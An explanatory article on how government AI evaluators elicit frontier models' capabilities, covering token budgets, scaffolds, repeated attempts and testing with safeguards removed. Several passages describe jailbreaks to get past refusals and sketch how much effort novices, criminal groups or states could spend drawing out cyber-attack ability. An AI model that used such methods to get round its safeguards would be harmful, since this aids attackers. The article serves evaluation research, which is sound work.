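# Capability elicitation for frontier AI models, and how government evaluators share their methods

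## What capability elicitation is and which government bodies do it

Capability elicitation means drawing out what a trained AI model can do, so that tests do not underestimate it. Evaluators rewrite prompts, attach tools, let the model use more computing power, remove its refusals or train it a little further, and then test it again. Elicitation matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because governments and developers use the scores to judge whether such a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Several governments now run bodies that do this testing.

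### One model under two setups

In a "capture the flag" security exercise, participants succeed by finding the flag, a string of text hidden in a target computer system. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses this format extensively, in part because a program can check the answer.

An evaluator can put such an exercise to a model as a single question, describing the target in one message and looking for the flag in the model's one reply. The model cannot inspect the machine, so at best it can describe how a person would search for the flag. The evaluator can also give the same model a command line connected to the target, a program that returns the output of every command to the model, and a limit of ten million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to read and write before the run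 stops. The model can then list files, try an attack, read the error message and try something else. If it finds the flag only in the second run, both scores are valid results for the same unaltered model.

Testing a model with a single question measures what someone gets from one message in a chat window, while testing it with tools and more computing measures what someone can get after building those tools and paying for the computing. A ministry worried about organised hackers needs the second kind of test, because such hackers will bring their own tools. A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails learns little from that test and would do better to test the model under the conditions its customers will meet.

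A capability is a model's ability to complete some kind of task under stated conditions, so a claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without those conditions. The main ones are the scaffold, the token budget and the safeguards. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write on a task before the evaluator stops it, such as ten million tokens. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

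The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get with more or better elicitation. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks with a plain prompt and 55 of the same 100 with a good scaffold, the plain test had a gap of at least 25 points. The full gap may be larger, because evaluators can only measure it against the best attempt so far, and a better scaffold may raise the score again. In its early account, UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

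### How the institutes define the term

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes elicitation as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, in order to examine the upper limit of those abilities. This definition suits AISI's search for dangerous abilities.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, keeps much of this wording but widens the aim. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level relevant to what the evaluator set out to measure, and states that this level need not be the upper bound. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. Many of them will help businesses and public agencies decide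 whether to adopt a system, and these clients often want to know about ordinary performance. A hospital testing how well a model summarises patients' notes, with the prompt its staff will use, still needs some elicitation, because a formatting fault could make the model misread half the notes and lower its score.

The Network's wording also covers both underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities. With poor elicitation, evaluators can miss an ability that the default settings hide. They can also overfit, tuning the setup so closely to particular test questions that the score no longer holds for others.

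For comparisons between models, the Network separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should use the same criteria and the same graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ when the evaluator wants to know what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about that model. But the prompt must stay the same when the evaluator wants to know how several models respond to that particular prompt.

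The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this work "performance optimisation" in its guidance document AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* released that guidance as a first public draft, with comments open until 31 March 2026. NIST's term suggests pushing the score as high as possible, which the Network's definition does not require, so a reader who sees it in a test report should check what level of performance the evaluators were aiming for.

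### The families of technique

Prompting requires the fewest resources and is usually the first technique evaluators try. They clarify the instructions, use the format the model handles best, or ask the model to plan and break the task into parts. They can write and test these variants by hand or have another model do it. Evaluators can also adjust the settings that govern how a model produces text, such as temperature, which makes output more predictable or more varied, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

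Tools let a model do things it cannot do by writing text alone. UK AISI lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access. A model that makes mistakes in long arithmetic can write a short program, run it in the interpreter and read the result.

Evaluators can also let the model try more than once. They can generate several answers and pick the best, or count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If a model succeeds on a task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Whether that figure is meaningful outside the test depends on the task, because the user has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacker knows at once when a password works, so nine failures only take time, but a novice with ten different recipes for a chemical, one of them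 correct, may be unable to tell which one it is.

A scaffold combines these pieces. It usually sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result, and repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. It may also keep notes for the model or help it recover from errors. Some setups run several instances of the same model, which criticise one another's work or debate towards an answer. Each extra instance uses more tokens, so a fair comparison between one instance and five has to take the budget into account.

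Safeguards are another obstacle, because a model that refuses to discuss a toxin scores zero on questions about it, even if it could answer them. The evaluator can either look for a jailbreak (an input that gets past the refusal) or ask the developer for a version with weaker safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, developers frequently give the American testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

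Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Evaluators train the model on examples from the domain they are testing, such as questions and answers, and then test it on other examples. To do this, they need either the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or a developer service that fine-tunes the model on request. UK AISI listed the launch of such a service as a possible reason to retest a released model, since customers could then draw out abilities that the original test missed.

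### Neighbouring tests that answer other questions

Elicitation is part of measuring capability, and much confusion comes from treating its results as measures of something else. The Network distinguishes capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, safeguard tests and human uplift studies.

A propensity evaluation estimates how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as breaking a rule to finish a task. Heavy elicitation can ruin such a test, because urging a model to use every means available changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. A capability score does not show how often a model will use that capability. A model that can break into a server under strong prompting may never attempt it in ordinary use.

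Safeguard testing measures how well a model's protections withstand attack. It shares techniques with capability elicitation, especially jailbreaks, but evaluators report how much work it took to get past the model's refusals, whereas in a capability test they report what the model could do once it no longer refused. A developer can receive a bad result on one and a reassuring result on the other for the same model.

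An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI uses these studies to learn which levels of capability should cause concern. It then tracks those levels with automated tests, because human studies take too long to cover every domain. Agreed practices for uplift studies are also still at an early stage, and NIST opened a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment only in November 2026.

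These categories overlap in practice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US centre, partly to show how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 per cent of the time. In most scenarios, they answered even questions they had recognised as open to misuse. The accuracy scores measure capability, while the answers to those questions are evidence about propensity and safeguards. Neither result compares novices with and without a model, so the uplift remains an inference, though perhaps a reasonable one.

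### The public bodies

| Body | Role | What its testing rests on |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025) | Tests frontier models before and after release; also tests safeguards | Cooperation with the companies |
| The US centre, within NIST (US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | Leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security; develops guidelines | Voluntary agreements with developers |
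| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Law: the Act makes evaluation of frontier models compulsory |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Canadian institute) | Funds research, carries out joint tests with other countries, issues guidance | A government programme; its description of its work mentions no power over developers |
| French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean bodies | Take part in the Network's work on shared methods | National law decides; membership of the Network does not settle the point |

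UK AISI began building its testing team in November 2023 and describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of frontier AI. It does not claim to certify anything. It considers the science too young for an outside test to assure anyone that a system is safe, but sees such tests as useful for checking companies' claims and giving governments early warning.

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets as a turn away from "safety". In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes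 confusion among federal agencies*. The body's current official name, given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, followed that autumn, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using it by 12 October. The subject matter has not changed. Guidance to the Marine Corps under the same order applies "super intelligence" to the technologies that US statute defines as AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI.

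Voluntary agreements have given the US centre deep access to developers' models. According to a NIST announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The agreements it then signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. NIST also reported that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, so the terms can change with the administration.

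Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a separate American scheme with a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Participating developers whose models cross the threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them. This scheme is also voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party can catch a mistake.

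Law plays a larger part in Europe. The AI Act requires evaluations, and its accompanying code of practice requires them to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the test). The nearest equivalents in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. A developer's duty to evaluate or report differs from a public body's right to run its own test.

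The Canadian AI Safety Institute works mainly through research. A federal ministry leads it, the National Research Council supplies expertise, and the research organisation CIFAR funds outside scientists. Joint testing with other countries is among the projects the government directs itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and the Network's guidance cites the kit several times. Australia and Kenya are the Network's remaining members.

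These bodies differ in resources and independence as much as in legal footing. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent leader that November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, while others think the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. For another government that wants to rely on American results, the halt in publication is the more immediate problem, because it cannot check a score without knowing how the test was set up.

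## Why a measured score depends on the effort spent

Evaluators have studied the token budget more closely than any other condition attached to a capability score, and most of that work dates from 2026. For years, raising the budget mainly added expense, because older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that this was no longer true.

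### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens. Irregular set its limit at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the reply it gets back. Runs of that length overflow a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI's scaffold therefore used compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary so the model can continue.

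Both generations scored higher with larger token budgets, and the newer one gained more. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the models solved another 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

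The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same amount each time it doubled the token budget, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds three percentage points, for example, that gain takes 2.5 million extra tokens when starting from 2.5 million, and 25 million extra when starting from 25 million. A single run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but testing one model on 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000.

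AISI acknowledged that it had enough runs to show that scores rise with budget, but too few to fix the true success rate at any one budget. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, suggested that scores on some software tasks might not rise with budget in the same way.

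### A curve in place of a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the test to mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. (Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training.) They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public benchmarks with one simple scaffold.

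Every model tried every task ten times. In five attempts it got the same neutral acknowledgement whatever it submitted, and in the other five the scaffold reported whether each answer was right. The model could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or until a second model judged that it had given the same answer three times in a row. Runs with feedback also ended at the first correct answer. The researchers combined these results with AISI's earlier data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

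They used the runs to draw capability curves, which plot score against budget. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On a task scored as right or wrong, the height of the curve at a given budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. One run to 10 million tokens therefore gives a result for every smaller budget too. But this method also means that the curve can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

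The right-hand end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues divided the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted anything below one percentage point per tenfold increase as a plateau. A model that scores 60 per cent at 25 million tokens and 61 per cent at 50 million is gaining about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its curve is still rising and 61 per cent is only a lower bound. The scores of all ten models that AISI had tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

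On the public benchmarks, the gain beyond the budgets that other evaluators typically use varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions across many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
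| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks, and its margin of error is almost as large as the gain. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's later summary of the same programme, reports a larger gain on the software benchmarks than the two figures here, about 25 per cent when the budget rose from 1 to 10 million tokens. The gains differ because they were measured from different starting budgets. Public tests of software skills often allow several million tokens already, so most of that 25 per cent lies within budgets that other evaluators use.

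HealthBench is the most important exception for anyone considering raising every budget, because all six models reached their plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit, which it can't do when answering a medical question from memory. This is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues also allow for more mundane causes, such as a scaffold poorly suited to the benchmark or a grader that cannot tell good answers from better ones.

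A cap on time can matter as much as a cap on tokens. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can write tasks for training other models. When the model Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and its best category changed from office automation tasks to scientific ones. This result covers only one model on 24 source tasks, but it shows that a tight time limit can distort comparisons between skills as well as lower the total score.

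Readers often cannot tell how much effort went into a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of results on their benchmarks and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

When a run uses ten million tokens, most of them are text the model is re-reading. A scaffold typically sends the model the whole history at every turn, and these studies count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads about 100,000 tokens on the fiftieth turn and about 2.5 million over all fifty. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens stops the run after about fifty commands.

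Tasks that take people longer generally need more commands. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task. That number rose with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Using the lowest count for each task excludes much of the waste from unproductive steps.

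A fixed token cap gives short tasks a full attempt but cuts long ones off partway. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it on less than 30 million tokens. A footnote to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a smaller case, with six cyber tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth every time too when AISI removed the cap. Its failures on that task under the cap therefore didn't show whether it had the skill.

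However, the time a task takes a human is only loosely related to the number of tokens an agent needs. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, which does not fit AISI's rule of thumb that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task. AISI expects the minimum number of tokens needed to shift as models improve, and it has tested the relation only in software and cyber work.

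The token cap also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses a rate of 80 per cent. It can estimate the horizon at a given budget from its long runs by counting any success that came after that many tokens as a failure. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

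A larger token budget also increased the measured rate of progress. Among models from the preceding year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60 per cent steeper, in doublings per month, at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a trend that doubled every eight months at the lower budget would double every five months at the higher one. An analyst who used only the low-budget trend would expect each new level of capability to arrive later than it does.

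The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's earlier account gave the longest task in this suite as 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer tasks since, 14 hours is beyond anything it had tested. AISI also warned that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The larger budget can only add successes to the same runs, so the direction of the change is reliable, but its size is much less certain.

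AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is low. It keeps the cap because it can compare models from 2024 and 2026 only at the same budget, and because without the cap it would have almost nothing left to measure in the newest models. At that budget, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 until February 2026. That figure is useful for following a trend but is a poor guide to what the latest model can do.

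### Why newer models gain more

A long run is only useful if the model avoids mistakes it cannot recover from. A model that makes such a mistake on 3 per cent of its steps has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without one, so a 100-step budget is mostly wasted on it. If the rate falls to 0.3 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. Real models are messier than this, but the example shows how a modest improvement per step can make a large difference at high budgets.

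McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, reliability is how often it solves a task that it can reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed. On the cyber tasks, they estimated by regression a difference of about 49 percentage points between the oldest and newest models for a task of average difficulty. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

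Efficiency improved less consistently. By the same kind of regression, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the cyber tasks, or about 40 per cent as many when the comparison covers only tasks that every model could solve. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models have therefore improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more often, and harder tasks need a larger budget. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, so progress is less uniform than the averages suggest.

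Using more tokens is not in itself a sign of ability. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using about 11 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using about 35 million. OpenAI's models used few tokens on small circuits and more on large ones. Most of the open-weight models already used many tokens on small circuits, which left them less room to increase their use on large ones. When an evaluator gives two models the same token cap, one may use its tokens less effectively than the other.

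### Many attempts instead of one long one

Tokens can also go into the repeated attempts that pass@k counts. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 18 per cent in 10 attempts and 87 per cent in 100. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 100 attempts cost $1,000, a small expense for a criminal group that expects to steal more.

By the same arithmetic, a test can easily miss a rare success. An evaluator who makes five attempts at a task like this one has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and with ten attempts the chance is still 82 per cent. A model that scores zero could therefore still give someone who tries 100 times an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

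Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail without changing the benchmark average. Suppose a model averages 2 per cent on 100 tasks. If it has a 2 per cent chance on each task, it will solve about 87 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, it will still solve only two. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to compute pass@k task by task. With n runs of a task and c successes among them, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten runs, pass@5 is 50 per cent, because half of all groups of five runs include the success.

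Models can get stuck before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92 and 100 per cent of the runs without feedback ended because the model had begun to repeat its answer. A fresh run clears the history that led to the repetition, but the model still has the same gaps in knowledge, so the attempts are not fully independent. Attempts also stop being independent when a failure changes the target. A real network may lock the account after three wrong passwords or alert someone to the intrusion. AISI's simulated networks are undefended, so a failed attempt on them has no such consequence.

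If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts but cannot recognise the one that worked has to choose at random, so the chance of success is still 2 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model received feedback from the scaffold on whether it was right, and 9 points when it did not.

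An evaluator with a fixed total budget has to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, they raised it from 63 to 65 per cent, and only once the total budget was near 10 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each short run ended before making meaningful progress. Three of the later models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

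The largest gain from short runs, from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench, is somewhat doubtful. A language model graded those answers, and its scores scattered widely around those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go both ways. But pass@10 keeps the best of ten attempts, so one overly generous grade can produce a success, and grading errors raise the score even if they are unbiased on each attempt.

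*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines the same choice over a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, which convert win rates into a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Drawing ten times as many independent answers and keeping the best raises the rating by exactly 400 points, because if one answer is compared with ten others drawn the same way, the odds are ten to one that the best of the eleven is among the ten. At small budgets, where agents could build on their earlier steps, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all of them were gaining less than that when the benchmarks were pooled, although they were still improving. Past that point, starting a new run helps more than extending the current one, again provided that someone can pick out the best answer.

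### The scaffold can matter more than the budget

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing a long conversation.

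Those are the best results for each harness, and they come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent without OpenAI's features and 98.6 per cent with them, so nearly all of the difference remains. With reasoning effort switched off, it still scored 96.7 per cent with the features, far above its best result without them. The higher headline score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the lower one. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, OpenAI's features cut total token use by 49 per cent.

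The cause is what information the model retains. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier test of these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In that July's official harness, the model lost its hidden reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time, and the oldest moves were dropped once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

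OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it. The two sides still disagree about which score should count. ARC Prize wants a plain interface that is the same for every company, because otherwise it cannot compare their models fairly, and it thinks a truly general system should manage without special help. OpenAI replies that its customers use the model with these features on, so a score without them describes a product nobody uses. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both.

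Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, was Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large advance.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures scaffold effects on more practical work, using SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. It compares the strongest available model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, and it has narrowed since. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, or whether the benchmark had become too easy and developers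 had not yet built scaffolds for the newest models. A summary by the industry body techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that better access to tools through the scaffold consistently helped on AISI's own cyber tests.

Before these tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as a given technique. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with 5C does without it, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. They applied this measure to published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and better fine-tuning data.

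Most of the techniques gained a factor of more than 5, and some more than 20. Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing. Adding the tools took about 0.1 per cent as much computing as Toolformer's original training. Other techniques took little computing to set up but a lot to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers gained a factor of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing.

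These multipliers should be treated as rough estimates for 2023 models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and often could give only a lower bound. A technique that improves arithmetic also helps with far fewer tasks than more training does. Developers have since built some of the techniques into models. Asking a model to think step by step was then worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, but reasoning models now do it unprompted. The argument about cost holds up better, because anyone with access to a model can still write a scaffold for it.

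### Does a high-budget score overstate ordinary use?

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet will not use 50 million tokens on it, or have a scaffold that confirms when the answer is right. On this view, a score from a large token budget reflects conditions that almost no user has, and publishing it alarms people for no good reason.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, using either the first or the last answer submitted, which is closer to what a user would receive. The share of tasks solved dropped on most benchmarks, and it dropped most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. A capability curve that credits the best answer at any point therefore gives the model too much credit when the user cannot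 check the result.

But a test that gives a model few tools or tokens can just as easily understate what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness lacked features that every user of its products already has. Large token budgets can also be affordable. In AISI's study with Irregular, cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. A company that lets an agent work on its software overnight may well use millions of tokens as a matter of routine.

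Irregular's measure, cost per success, makes the dispute easier to settle. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If a million tokens cost 20 cents and every run uses its whole budget, a success costs $8 at the small budget and about $33 at the large one. A user who has many similar problems and needs to solve only some of them is better off with short runs. A user who needs to solve one particular hard problem may need long runs, because short runs may never solve it. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises as models use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

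The objection therefore applies to a single high-budget score presented as typical, but not to the whole curve. The low end of the curve is the better guide to casual use, and the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could get, provided the model did not cheat. Which part should guide a decision depends on the threat. Token prices also keep falling, as AISI points out, so a result that only a well-funded group can afford this year may be cheap enough for many more people later.

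## Choosing how hard to try and what access to ask for

A capability curve covers many budgets, but the evaluator still has to choose the prompts, the safeguards and the version of the model. These choices depend on whether the score should measure the most a model can do, how well it performs in ordinary use, or how it compares with other models. They also determine what access the evaluator has to request from the developer, since some elicitation techniques need more than ordinary customers get.

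### Upper bound, typical performance or comparison

An evaluator who wants the upper bound of a model's capability should fit the setup to that model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of adjusting prompts between runs to reduce refusals and make the task clearer to the model. It asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Evaluators would also set reasoning effort high, raise the token budget until the score levels off, and ask the developer to remove safeguards. They can score by pass@k if the user they have in mind could recognise a successful attempt.

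To measure typical performance, evaluators should test the model as the customer uses it, with the same prompt, token budget and safeguards, and report the average over all attempts instead of the best one. They should also test through the customer's provider, because several companies may host the same open-weight model. The Network warns that their versions can differ in how much text they accept and how precisely they store the weights, either of which can change what the model is able to do.

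Evaluators comparing models have to score every model the same way, but they don't have to use the same prompts. Suppose model A solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks with a shared prompt, and model B solves 30 per cent. With a prompt written for each model, A solves 45 per cent and B solves 50 per cent. A company that has already decided to use the shared prompt should choose A, but a government that wants to know which model could do more harm should worry more about B.

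Comparing tuned scores is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into each model. If an institute spends three weeks on one model and an afternoon on another, the gap in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The institute can reduce this problem by fixing the engineering hours and token budget for each model in advance.

Comparisons can also have regulatory consequences. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, does not require a developer to bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of light-weight benchmarks. A careless prompt could lower a more dangerous model's score enough to meet that condition, so it matters that the code's general rules on model evaluation also apply to these benchmarks.

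### Matching effort to an actor

The upper bound also depends on who is using the model. The AI Security Institute says malicious actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much computing power they can get, and how much they know about the field, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers.

The table below applies these differences to an attack on a company's network. All its figures are illustrative and based on a price of 20 cents per million tokens, so a run of 50 million tokens costs $10. The size of the criminal group comes from the EU Code of Practice, which describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That description was written for protecting model weights from theft, not for elicitation, but it is a reasonable starting point here.

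| | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the model | $200 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Runs of 50 million tokens | 20 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| People and time | One person, a few weeks | Ten professionals, several months | Hundreds of specialists, several years |
| Expertise | Can see that a password works, but not why an attack failed | Can diagnose most failures and build a scaffold | Can diagnose nearly all failures and has private knowledge of targets |
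| Ability to retrain a model | None, but can download a version that someone else retrained | Can fine-tune open weights on rented chips | Can retrain open or stolen weights at length on its own data |

A novice is limited more by skill than by money. Even $200 buys 20 long runs, but a novice cannot repair a scaffold that keeps failing and may not notice that the model is attacking the wrong machine. A test of what a novice could do should use a scaffold that anyone can download and instructions that a beginner could write. If a security expert steers the model through the task, the score partly reflects the expert's knowledge. The evaluator should leave the safeguards on unless the weights are public, but should also try published jailbreaks.

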